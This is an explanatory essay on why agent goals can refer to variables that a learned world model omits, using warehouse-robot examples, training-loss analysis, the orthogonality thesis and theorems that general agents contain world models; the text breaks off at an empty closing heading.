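# Goals referring to variables a learned world model does not represent

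## World models, goals, and the ways a variable can be missing

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what will happen, given the present situation and an action. Engineers train such models on video and robot data, and an agent can then use the predictions to compare actions before it takes one. No world model covers everything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a model as capturing selected properties relevant to its purpose, and says it need not reproduce every detail of reality.

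A problem arises when someone gives an agent a goal about a detail that its world model leaves out. The goal variable is the quantity that determines how well the agent has met its goal. The model may represent this variable only vaguely or not at all, and for some goals no model could represent it. Depending on the case, the fix may take one line of code or be impossible. These differences bear on the orthogonality thesis, the well-known claim that an artificial mind's intelligence and goals can vary independently.

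### One round of planning

Many planning agents share the same few parts. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes a design proposed by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in which a perception module estimates the state of the world, an actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores those results. In recent robot planners, the world model consists of an encoder, which turns observations into an internal state called the latent state, and a predictor, which predicts how that state changes under given actions. An objective scores the predicted results, and a planner searches for the actions with the best score. The latent state is a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers that summarises the situation.

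For example, a warehouse robot has a camera and one arm, and its supervisor gives it a photograph of how the scene should look when the job is done. One round of planning then runs as follows.

1. The encoder converts the current camera image into a latent state z, and the photograph into a goal state g.
2. The planner draws up a few hundred candidate sequences of arm movements.
3. For each candidate, the predictor computes the latent state that would follow the first movement, feeds its own output back in for the second, and so on until it reaches a final predicted state ẑ.
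4. The objective gives each candidate a cost, commonly the squared distance ‖ẑ − g‖².
5. The planner keeps the cheapest candidates, tries variations on them, and sends the opening movements of the best one to the arm. The robot takes a new image and the round begins again.

The goal influences the choice of action only through the cost in step 4. Some designs replace the photograph with a learned reward function, but that function also takes the predicted latent state as input. So two plans that lead to the same predicted latent state receive the same cost, however different their real outcomes would be.

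This limits what better prediction can achieve. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that how far a planner falls short of the best plan is controlled by the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans the planner considers. A missing goal variable sets a minimum for that gap. Suppose two plans share a predicted state but have true costs of 2 and 10. The objective assigns both the same cost, so it will be wrong about one of them by at least 4, however well the model predicts everything else.

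### When a variable counts as represented

Zhu distinguishes the latent state, which the agent builds from its observations and its memory of earlier ones, from the true state of the environment. The two need not match one to one, so a quantity can exist in the environment and have no counterpart in the model.

A variable counts as represented if a small function, called a readout or probe, can recover its value as precisely as the goal requires, both from the current latent state and from the states the predictor produces, as far ahead as the plan extends. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, build both requirements into the training of robot-arm models. They take the required precision from the task's success criterion, and they apply the same linear readout to the encoder's and predictor's outputs because the planning cost compares a predicted state with an encoded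 one.

The definition includes precision because the same latent state can be adequate for one goal and not another. A state that locates the robot's hand to within 5 cm is precise enough for waving the hand over a box but not for gripping a narrow handle. The second test catches cases where the encoder registers a variable but the predictor loses it. If the predictor drops a wet patch on the warehouse floor after two steps, the robot could flag the patch but could not plan a route around it. The readout has to be small because a large enough function can sometimes reconstruct a variable from faint traces by performing computation that the model has not done.

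In a related definition, Zhu calls a latent state control sufficient if an agent using it can do as well as an agent using the whole history of observations and actions. Sufficiency depends on the task, so a state that suffices for stacking boxes may be useless for sorting them. Because the definition compares the state only with the history, a state can be control sufficient even if it omits a quantity that leaves no trace in the history.

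### The orthogonality thesis and its proviso

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) formulated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any" final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom says "more or less" because complex motivations require memory, and because an agent may only count as having a goal if the goal is integrated with its decision processes, which takes processing power. He also notes that a logically possible combination may not be easy to build in practice.

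In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky states a stronger version, that the existence of an intelligent agent pursuing a goal involves no extra difficulty beyond the computational tractability of the goal itself. In his supporting thought experiment, aliens offer people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so an agent that simply wants paperclips need have none either. The proviso about tractability excludes goals that would defeat the paid worker too, such as his example of making a cryptographic hash (a scrambled digital fingerprint) of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay defending a slightly narrower thesis, makes a similar exception for goals so unwieldy that an agent would need five years each time it checked them.

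The same essay observes that the thesis is easiest to demonstrate for an agent whose utility function, its numerical score for outcomes, is a separate module, because anyone can then replace it with another. The warehouse robot appears to fit this description, with its objective separate from its world model, but the objective takes the model's latent states as input. If a new objective needs a variable that those states do not represent, somebody must first extend the model. How much work this takes depends on what the model already contains as well as on the goal. Two robots could be equally good at all their present work, yet one might take up a new goal at once while the other needed a month of retraining. On its face, that month is an extra difficulty of the kind the strong thesis rules out.

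A comment under the LessWrong post *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* goes further and rejects the thesis because some goals do not fit into insufficiently complex world models. That is too quick, because Yudkowsky claims only that a suitable agent exists among all possible designs, and he grants that particular designs cannot take every goal. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can only care about direct functions of its own sensory data. A defender can therefore point to another equally capable agent whose model does include the variable. It remains disputed whether that agent needs extra resources to represent the variable, and whether those resources count as part of the goal's tractability. The agent cannot just represent every variable in advance, since being able to pursue any goal also takes substantial resources. A missing variable is a problem even for one agent working alone, so this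 dispute is separate from the one raised by *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), which attacks the strong thesis on the basis of which goals would survive competition between agents.

"Tractability" also lumps together three tasks, definition, estimation and steering, which can differ enormously in difficulty for a single goal. Definition means stating what the goal variable is in terms the agent can compute with. Estimation means finding the variable's present value, and steering means finding actions that change it as desired.

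### Five goals for a warehouse robot

#### Encoded but unread

Suppose the robot has to leave a red crate at a marked spot, and its latent state records and predicts the crate's position to the centimetre. The variable passes both tests. But the objective measures distance across the whole latent vector, and that distance also changes with the lighting, the pose of the arm and the other boxes on the shelf. A plan that leaves the crate a metre away but reproduces the rest of the photograph may score better than a plan that delivers it. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, diagnoses this fault in a simulated navigation task, where the encoder represented the position the planner needed but the objective failed to use it. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) points out that such an objective can also favour a place that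 looks like the target but is on the wrong side of a wall.

The repair is easy and only requires defining an objective that reads out the crate's position. Estimation then takes little or no extra work. Steering takes no more work than planning usually does, because the predictor already predicts the crate's future position.

#### Visible but too coarse

Now the robot must bring its hand within 2 cm of a handle, the tolerance that Hara and Suzuki set for the hand in a block-stacking task. The hand is clearly visible in the camera image, but the encoder compresses many thousands of pixel values into a few hundred numbers. Suppose these numbers preserve the hand's position only to within about 4 cm. Plans that end 1 cm and 3 cm from the handle may then receive nearly the same cost, although only the first succeeds.

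Defining the variable takes no effort, since it is a distance in centimetres. Estimating it takes modest effort, because the information is in the image and a separate hand detector could extract it. But a detector works only on images the camera has already taken. Steering takes further training, because the robot needs a predictor that represents the position at the finer grain to compare plans in advance. A robot that moves a little, looks, and moves again can avoid some of that training when it is only positioning its hand. This approach doesn't help if the first mistake breaks something.

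#### Known only by measurement

A robot must put every carton over 20 kg on the bottom shelf. Two sealed cartons look the same, but one holds pillows and the other holds floor tiles. A better camera encoder would not help, because identical images produce identical latent states. *Physical AI* (2026) lists mass among the properties that an agent can observe only indirectly, and notes that force measurements during a lift supply evidence about it. *IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a collection of robot manipulation tasks, has a category for such hidden states, in which passive vision does not reveal the relevant variable and the robot has to act to find it out.

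Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the weight. The robot needs a force sensor and time for a trial lift. It also needs memory, since an encoder that uses only the current image will lose the weight estimate once the carton is back on the floor. The planner must value the trial lift even though it brings no carton closer to its shelf, which requires a latent state that represents uncertainty about the weight. Once the weight is known, the rest is easy, because a sealed carton's weight doesn't change and the robot only has to carry it to the right place.

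#### Washed out by the dynamics

Suppose an agent's goal is for the number of air molecules in the left half of a room to be even. If the agent's model includes molecules, it can define this variable in one line, but estimating it is much harder. An ordinary room holds roughly 10²⁷ molecules, and miscounting by one reverses the answer. Even a perfect count would be out of date immediately, because every molecule that crosses the middle of the room changes whether the total is even.

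Steering requires forecasting those crossings, but collisions between molecules magnify the smallest uncertainty about where each one started. According to *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, an essay on which variables stay predictable, this eventually ruins predictions of a gas's large-scale behaviour, apart from conserved quantities such as energy. The same would happen to a superintelligence's predictions, because its measurements also have finite precision. The essay compares this to a randomly chosen function that turns a million bits into one. Somebody who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits still has almost no information about the output. If the function instead reports whether the number of 1s is even, a single unknown bit is enough to make the output completely uncertain.

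Participants in the forum discussion *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* disagreed about a milder question, which half of the box will hold more molecules after 20 seconds. One side expected some large-scale structure to remain predictable. Such structure would not help with evenness, which depends equally on every molecule. The difficulty of steering evenness comes from the physics and hardly at all from the robot's particular model, so the aliens' paid worker would fail at this goal too.

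#### No observable effect

The warehouse owner wants to ship only blessed boxes, and insists that a blessing changes nothing about a box's look, weight or behaviour. If the owner is right, a blessed box and an ordinary one will give the robot the same observations whatever it does, so no sensor or amount of training data will let a model tell them apart. The robot therefore can't estimate whether a box is blessed, or check whether an attempt to change that has worked.

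The owner can change the definition, for example by adding that a box becomes blessed when a priest reads certain words over it. The robot then only has to watch for the reading and keep a list of blessed boxes. Without some such rule, the robot would have to work out what in the world, if anything, "blessed" refers to. This is an instance of the pointers problem, the problem of saying what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to the unobserved variables on which an agent's values depend.

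## How training decides which variables a world model keeps

Engineers usually choose a loss rather than list the variables a world model should represent. The loss is a number that measures the model's errors on its training data, and an optimiser adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce it. A variable ends up in the latent state if storing it lowers the loss and the state has room for it. Whether the warehouse robot can take up a new goal therefore depends largely on what its designers trained it to predict, possibly long before anyone thought of the goal.

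### The smallest state that predicts the future

Suppose first that data and computing power are unlimited, and that the designers want the most compact state that still predicts as well as possible. Computational mechanics, a field that studies how processes store information, describes this state exactly. It groups two histories together whenever they imply the same probabilities for everything that may follow. Researchers call these groups causal states. They are the coarsest grouping that keeps predictions as good as possible, so a finer one would only store differences that don't affect the predictions.

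Suppose a world has two visible bits, A and B. At each step, A keeps its value with probability 0.9, and B is set by a fresh toss of a fair coin. The bits have four possible combinations, but a history that ends in A = 1, B = 0 and one that ends in A = 1, B = 1 imply the same odds for every later observation. These histories therefore belong to the same causal state, and the world has only two causal states, one for each value of A.

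Information theory gives the same result in numbers. Without any knowledge of the present, the next value of A is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the present value of A reduces this to the uncertainty of a 90/10 split:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

A's current value gives about 0.53 bits of information about its next value. B's gives none, because the next toss is equally uncertain whatever B's current value is. A minimal predictive state therefore stores A and drops B.

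If an agent gets one point each time its action matches the present value of B, and it chooses its actions from the minimal predictive state, it will be right 50% of the time. An agent that could use B would be right every time. B is visible when the agent chooses, but further training on the same prediction task would not help, because the model already predicts as well as possible.

Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, points out that a state can be sufficient for predicting observations but insufficient for control. Two histories can imply the same future observations but different best actions, and the state may not distinguish them unless it must also preserve what determines the reward. The model in the example would need B if it had to predict the next reward for each possible action. Kim also describes a safer target, the exact belief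 state, which gives the probability of every possible present condition of the environment. Together with a correct account of how the environment works, it suffices for any reward that depends on the environment's state. In the two-bit world, a belief state contains both bits because it describes the environment's present condition, including the parts that aren't needed to predict observations.

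### Reconstructing observations

Dreamer agents, which learn to act by practising inside their own world models, get most of their training signal from reconstruction. A decoder rebuilds the camera image from the latent state, and the loss measures how far the result differs from the real image. This objective keeps both bits of the example, since a decoder without B would draw half the images wrongly. The objective also favours hidden quantities that help to draw later images.

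A drawback of summing a loss over pixels is that it weights each variable by the area it affects. If a loose bolt on the warehouse floor covers four of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 image, a model that omits it gets about 0.1% of the image wrong. A patch of moving sunlight might cover a third. When the latent state has limited capacity, training therefore favors encoding the sunlight over the bolt.

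Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, measured how much such clutter lowers performance. They trained DreamerV3 on six simulated movement tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. Its average score was 777 against a static background, but 397 when a randomly chosen frame of natural video appeared behind the figure at every step. Their own system, which learns to mask out parts of the image before encoding and reconstructs only the rest, scored 490 against the changing background. It scored only 708 against the static one, and on one running task it scored 474 where DreamerV3 scored 724. The mask evidently removes some things the controller could have used. The system learns what to keep partly by predicting the agent's last action, and Islam and Huber acknowledge that the features useful for this may differ from those that matter for long-run reward.

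Researchers disagree about whether reconstruction is worth the capacity it uses. LeCun, whose design for planning agents the previous section described, considers rebuilding pixels a waste. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, agrees that exact reconstruction should not be the final aim, but values it as a way to trace what a compressed representation has lost. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, favour a generative loss tied to the observed data. Reconstruction has an advantage for an agent that may receive unforeseen goals, because nobody has to guess in advance which visible things will matter.

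### Predicting in latent space

Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, have no decoder. The predictor is trained to predict the encoder's representation of the next observation, and the loss is the distance between the prediction and that representation. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which presents a large video model of this kind, describes omitting detail as a benefit because the model can learn the path of a moving object and ignore the exact position of each blade of grass.

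Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use a particularly simple version with two terms:

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(z)

The first term is the error in predicting the next latent state. With this term alone, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same useless code. The second term prevents this collapse by pushing the codes toward a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions.

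Suppose the latent state in the two-bit world is a single number that must take the values 0 and 1 equally often. If it stores A, the best prediction of the next value is 0.9 or 0.1, and the average squared error is 0.09. If it stores B, the best prediction is always 0.5 and the error is 0.25, so training selects A. If the latent state had a second number, the spreading term would bring in B as well, because A alone cannot spread the codes in two directions. Real images contain far more variety than the 192 numbers in LeWorldModel's latent state can hold, so hard-to-predict features compete with easier ones for space.

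In a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube, Maes and colleagues trained linear readouts on the world model's states. The readout for the cube's position had a correlation of 0.997 with the true value. For the cube's yaw, the direction it faces on the table, the correlation was 0.062, and a small nonlinear readout reached only 0.164. A planner using this model could plausibly put a carton where its supervisor wants it, but not with the label facing outwards. In a different task, which involves pushing a T-shaped block, a nonlinear readout recovered the block's angle with a correlation of 0.99, so angles are not always lost. One likely reason for the difference is that turning a large T changes its appearance and how it moves when pushed much more than turning a small cube does.

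What a world model is trained to predict can matter more than which sensor data it receives. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulation in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They scored each readout by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model that received touch data but predicted only its own future latent states scored about 0 for stiffness. A model that predicted touch without receiving it as input scored 0.43, and one that did both scored 0.50. A network trained directly to estimate stiffness from the sensor recordings scored 0.78.

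Tan and colleagues attribute this to the squared-error loss. The best prediction under such a loss is the average outcome given the latent state, so a variable lowers the loss only if knowing it shifts that average. Stiffness hardly changes where an object goes, but it changes the peak force on the finger. How far ahead the model predicts matters for the same reason, since an object's velocity has little effect on the next frame but a large effect on the sixteenth. In one setting, the velocity readout was 0.30 for a model trained to predict only the next latent state, and 0.64 when the model was also trained to predict 4 and 16 steps ahead.

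The same group repeated the test on recordings from a real robot. Before any training, a readout recovered the current force from the encoder's output with an R² of 0.91. After training on latent prediction alone, the readout could no longer recover force and its R² was below zero, although force was still among the inputs. Adding force to the prediction targets brought the R² to 0.88.

### Predicting only reward and value

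MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, trains its model even more narrowly. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) sets out the loss. The model simulates several moves ahead, and at each simulated step the loss compares three predictions with their targets: the immediate reward, the value (the total reward still to come) and the policy (the probabilities of the next actions). No term compares the predicted state with a real one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such a model may be wrong about most of what it could observe as long as it is right about value.

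Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the theory behind this. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, define the Bellman update at state s as

T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

which is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if they give the same update for every pair. Within those sets the models are interchangeable for planning, so a designer can pick whichever is simplest.

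In the two-bit world where the agent is rewarded for matching B, a model that contains only B is enough, because the immediate reward depends on B and the action, and the expected reward from later steps does not depend on A. The simplest adequate model therefore drops A, the only variable that the minimal predictive state kept. If the designers then change the task to matching A, the agent's success rate falls to 50%. Each model is ideal for its own training objective but does no better than chance on the task that the other handles easily.

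A model has less freedom to leave out variables as the sets of policies and functions grow. Grimm and colleagues prove that each additional policy or function can only rule out models, and that a large enough collection leaves only the true model, provided it was among the candidates. For a world with |S| states, |A| actions and known rewards, m independent policies and k independent functions leave at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) free dimensions in the model of how states follow one another. The two-bit world has four states, so with two possible actions this limit reaches zero at two policies and four functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops a weaker requirement, under which a model only has to give the right values for the chosen policies. This is closer to what MuZero's training requires.

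MuZero does not fully meet even that standard. Jinke He and colleagues trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three simple games, including Breakout, and tested how well their models predicted the rewards that different policies would earn. Errors grew as a policy moved away from the behaviour that had produced the training data. MuZero still plays well, partly because its search favours the actions its learned policy suggests, and the model is more accurate for those actions. A new goal usually calls for unfamiliar behaviour, for which the model's predictions are least reliable. The latent state may also lack the goal variable.

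### Predicting text

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Zhu notes that this objective was not designed to teach how environments behave, but that the training text is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences. Storing information from the earlier text helps the model when that information changes the odds of the later text. For example, if a model learns from warehouse logs that record which bay each crate went to, and later entries depend on the bay, then storing the bay improves its predictions. Storing the crate's angle on its shelf would not help unless the logs also recorded the angle.

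Text also describes much that no camera shows. People write about a box's weight, owner and contents, and even about whether a priest has blessed it. A language model may therefore have a concept of blessed boxes that a video model lacks, though having the concept isn't enough to identify which boxes in a particular warehouse are blessed.

Experiments on small models suggest that training on the next token produces a state that also holds information about later tokens. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on sequences from simple processes with a known hidden state. A linear readout recovered the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states. It also recovered distinctions that mattered only for tokens after the next one.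 This is close to the ideal that computational mechanics describes, and it implies the same limitation, which is that the state doesn't keep details of the text that have no consequences for any later text.

Tokenisation is a kind of encoding that happens before the model is trained to predict. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that a bigger model cannot recover geometry or contact information that the tokeniser discarded from video.

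### Competition for limited room

The variables discussed so far dropped out mainly because keeping them would not have lowered the loss. Variables that would lower the loss can also drop out when there are more of them than the latent state can hold. The classic study of this is *Toy Models of Superposition*, published by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct the list. Each feature had an importance (its weight in the loss) and a sparsity (how often it was absent).

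When features were present most of the time, the networks gave a separate direction to each of the most important ones and did not store the others. When features were rare, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. Rare features can share a dimension with little interference because they seldom occur together. For example, a network could store two features in one number, the first as a positive value and the second as a negative value. If each is present independently 10% of the time, they interfere only in the 1% of cases where both are present, whereas dropping the second feature would cause an error in the 10% of cases where it appears. If each were present 80% of the time, they would interfere in 64% of cases, and it could be better to keep only one.

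The training loss determines how important each variable is in this calculation. A variable that is vital to some future goal but barely affects present predictions has a low weight, so the network is less likely to keep it.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore connect this to the size of language models. With little superposition, their toy networks stored the most frequent features and ignored the rest, and the remaining error depended on how common the ignored features were. With strong superposition, the networks stored all features with some overlap, and the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width of the layer. The open language models they examined behaved like the networks with strong superposition. This suggests that a large model may more often represent a rare variable imprecisely than omit it, though imprecision can be just as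 bad for a goal with a strict tolerance.

### Small details that decide the outcome

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* names the loss of critical details as a main limitation of latent-space models. Its examples are the contact between a gripper and an object, a thin obstacle, a slight change in an object's pose, and a deformation. Each may cover only a few pixels and barely change the next frame, yet determine whether a plan works.

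Atari games provided early evidence. In 2022 Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret introduced IRIS, an agent that compresses each frame into 16 tokens and learns to play inside a model that predicts those tokens. With about two hours of play per game, its average score over 26 games was 1.05, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. In 2024 Alonso, Jelley and colleagues replaced the tokens with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, which predicts the frame itself. Their agent, DIAMOND, averaged 1.46 with the same amount of play. In Asterix, where enemies and prizes are small figures that IRIS's model sometimes confused, the score rose from about 850 to about 3,700. The agents also differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gain to visual detail, but confusing enemies with prizes clearly makes a model worse for training.

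Newer systems still trade detail for compactness. LeWorldModel encodes each frame in about 200 times fewer tokens than DINO-WM, a planner whose encoder comes from a vision model trained on some 124 million images. This lets it plan up to 48 times faster. But a nonlinear readout recovers the yaw of the robot's hand from DINO-WM's states with a correlation of 0.917, and from LeWorldModel's with only 0.213. The camera image evidently contains the angle, since DINO-WM's larger, differently trained encoder retains it. When Maes and colleagues decoded LeWorldModel's predicted states into images, the scene layout and the cube's movement were right, but the hand's angle drifted as the prediction went on. DINO-WM did only slightly better on the cube task itself, so the lost angle hardly mattered for that goal.

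### What survives without being needed

A world model's latent state can keep information that training did not reward. Maes and colleagues trained a separate decoder on LeWorldModel's states, and it could reconstruct much of the scene even though the model itself was not trained to reconstruct it. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks on artificial data in which they controlled which features mattered for the task. Training strengthened the relevant features but only partly suppressed the irrelevant ones. The trained networks also resembled their untrained versions more than they resembled networks trained on a different task.

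World models keep some variables partly because an untrained network already passes on much of its input. The force readout of 0.91, for example, came from an encoder with random weights. Training removes a variable only if it interferes with learning or takes up capacity that another could use. Other variables survive because they are entangled with useful ones. Some may summarise so much of their surroundings that almost any good predictor would need them, and the theory of natural latents is an attempt to make this idea precise.

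A model may also represent a variable that a readout fails to find. When Tan and colleagues looked for drag in the states of their fullest model while the finger was touching the object, a linear readout scored only 0.12. Yet when the object slid freely, the model predicted shorter slides as drag increased, at almost exactly the rate that physics requires. The model had information about drag, but either the linear readout could not detect it in that form or it was not evident during contact.

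But planning requires the predictor to use the variable correctly. Tan and colleagues trained another version of their model with extra targets that made drag easier to read. A linear readout then recovered the drag of sliding objects almost perfectly, but the model predicted that objects with more drag would slide further. A planner using this model would have pushed high-drag objects too gently, even though an engineer who checked only the readout would have concluded that the model represented drag.

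## What competence at many goals requires a model to contain

A model trained on one task can omit most of what another task would need. It is less clear what an agent that is good at a great many tasks can leave out. If being good at so many tasks requires a model to represent nearly everything, a highly intelligent agent will already represent the variable that a new goal refers to. Otherwise, some goals will require extra work even from such an agent.

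### The price of interchangeable goals

Many trained agents lack the separate, replaceable objective that makes the orthogonality thesis easy to picture. Model-free reinforcement learning trains a network to output actions or values directly, without first simulating what the actions would lead to. If engineers train a robot this way to stack boxes, the stacking goal shapes all of its weights, and the robot may be useless at sorting them.

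Engineers accept this because it saves computation and memory. Searching through simulated futures before every movement takes a lot of computation, while a trained policy needs only one pass through a network. A world model that serves only one goal can also leave out whatever that goal does not need. To keep its goals interchangeable, a robot would have to learn and store information that only other goals might need, and give up shortcuts that work for only one task. There are so many possible goals that complete interchangeability would take an extremely large amount of computation and memory.

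On this argument, a full separation of goals from intelligence is one end of a trade-off, and we should not expect it by default. People and current AI systems seem to be somewhere in the middle. How steeply the requirements on a model rise with generality may affect whether the future contains a few very general systems or many narrow ones.

This convincingly explains why trained agents are hard to redirect, but the orthogonality thesis only requires that a suitable agent could exist, such as an equally capable robot built for sorting from the start. Specialisation makes the thesis easier to defend, because the sorter can also leave out whatever it does not need.

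That reply leaves open how much the sorter requires. Whatever its final goal, a highly intelligent agent has to handle a huge range of intermediate tasks, such as obtaining parts, repairing itself and predicting what people will do. Two such agents with different final goals will therefore need much the same broad model. A particular goal adds whatever it requires beyond that model, and several theorems about general agents help to show what this could include.

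### Inferring a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well enough at a wide range of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, regardless of how the agent was built or trained. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P.

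A simple goal is to bring about one of a chosen set of states now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and an "or" can join several sequences into one goal. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, an agent with failure rate δ must have a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

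The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely the warehouse robot is to pick up a certain crate on a single attempt. The observer gives the robot the goal of making ten attempts, returning to the same starting position each time, and succeeding either at most r times or more than r times. The robot has to commit to one alternative with its first action.

If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 6 and "at most r" when r is 7. An observer who sees the agent switch at this point can infer that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74, without looking inside the robot. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state produces a complete model of the environment.

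Richens and colleagues show that the error of the resulting estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with P = 0.5, a perfect agent (δ = 0) that can handle goals of depth 51 gives an estimate of P with an error of at most 0.1. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for getting into position and one for the outcome, so a goal of depth 51 has room for 25 attempts. The bound of 0.1 is the standard deviation of the success rate over that many attempts. An agent with a failure rate of 90% gives the same accuracy if it can handle goals of depth 501. So even a very unreliable agent must have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

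Relative to P, the bound is much looser for rare events. With P = 0.001 and the same perfect agent at depth 51, the error can be about 0.006, which is six times P, so the estimate could be zero or seven times the true value. Bringing the error down to the size of P would take goals with about 2,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited depth or a non-zero failure rate may not need to learn some improbable transitions. If one crate in a thousand bursts when the robot lifts it, a generally competent robot may have no useful estimate of that risk. It would then need to learn more to pursue a new goal of avoiding burst crates.

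Agents that pursue only immediate goals need no such model. To make a crate move on the very next step, the robot only has to know which action is most likely to move it. Whether the chance is 40% or 90% doesn't matter. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent's choices, if it pursues only immediate goals, can't be used to derive useful bounds on any transition probability.

They also tried their method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. In this small environment, good average performance was enough for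 the method to recover a model with low average error.

### The goals must already mention the variable

The goals in the theorem refer to the environment's states, and whoever applies the theorem has to decide what those states include. The theorem therefore does not imply that a sufficiently general agent models everything.

Suppose the states record which shelf each crate is on but not which way the crate faces. An agent that is good at all goals about shelves must then have a model of how crates move between shelves, but it need not have a model of which way they face. If the states do include direction, the theorem assumes from the outset that the agent is also good at goals about direction, so it does not show that competence at goals about shelves alone guarantees a model of direction.

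An exception arises when the omitted variable affects the others. If crates facing the wrong way are more likely to fall off a shelf, the current shelf and the chosen action no longer determine the probabilities of what happens next. The theorem requires that they do, so direction has to be part of the state. This gives a broadly competent agent reason to model any variable that affects the outcomes of its many tasks enough to matter, but not one that affects none of them.

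An agent can be perfect at every goal about the states without knowing which of two variables in a state causes the other. Richens and colleagues consider two such variables, X and Y, where X causes Y. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal of the kind they study, but they almost always fit Y causing X equally well. The agent would need to know the causal direction to cope with certain changes to the environment itself, such as a fault that breaks the link between X and Y.

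The theorem also does not show that a small readout could recover a variable from the agent's latent state. The observer extracts the model by posing many goals and combining the answers. Richens and colleagues state that this shows the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An engineer who wants to attach a new objective may still have to do considerable work to make the information usable.

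### Agents that cannot see the whole state

Real robots rarely observe the full state of their surroundings, and their policies are often partly random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. With random policies, the failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise an agent could decide every bet by coin toss, which already gives it at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and depth 51, it rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

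Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals at which the agent must be competent. The original bets join many sequences with "or", because seven successes in ten attempts, for example, can occur in 120 orders. For agents without randomness, two sequences are enough. The observer can ask for either one success or an unbroken run of s failures. If the probability of success is 0.2, a perfect agent prefers seven failures in a row (21%) to one success (20%), but prefers one success to eight failures in a row (17%). Those two choices place the probability between about 0.19 and 0.20.

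The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that the agent never knows where it is. Because the goals have no deadline, an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts, and the only decision that matters is which side of the bet to take at the start. To choose well, it has to know the relevant probability but nothing else about its surroundings. It may even achieve the goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that the result could fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

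However, the theorem does not explain how the agent could have learned the probability. If all states look the same to the agent, it could not learn the probability through its own sensors, however much experience it had. It would need another source, such as a designer who writes the number into its weights.

An agent can be competent at many goals without a complete world model if the goals refer only to what it observes. In a world where every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals does not depend on the transition probabilities, so an observer could not recover them from the agent's behaviour. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme cases. This matters in practice because engineers usually train and test agents on what sensors can register. A robot can become excellent at every goal that engineers can check with its cameras without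 modelling a hidden difference that never affects the images. Rewards on unobservable states are a separate problem because even a complete model of the observations would not determine them.

### When the goal arrives late

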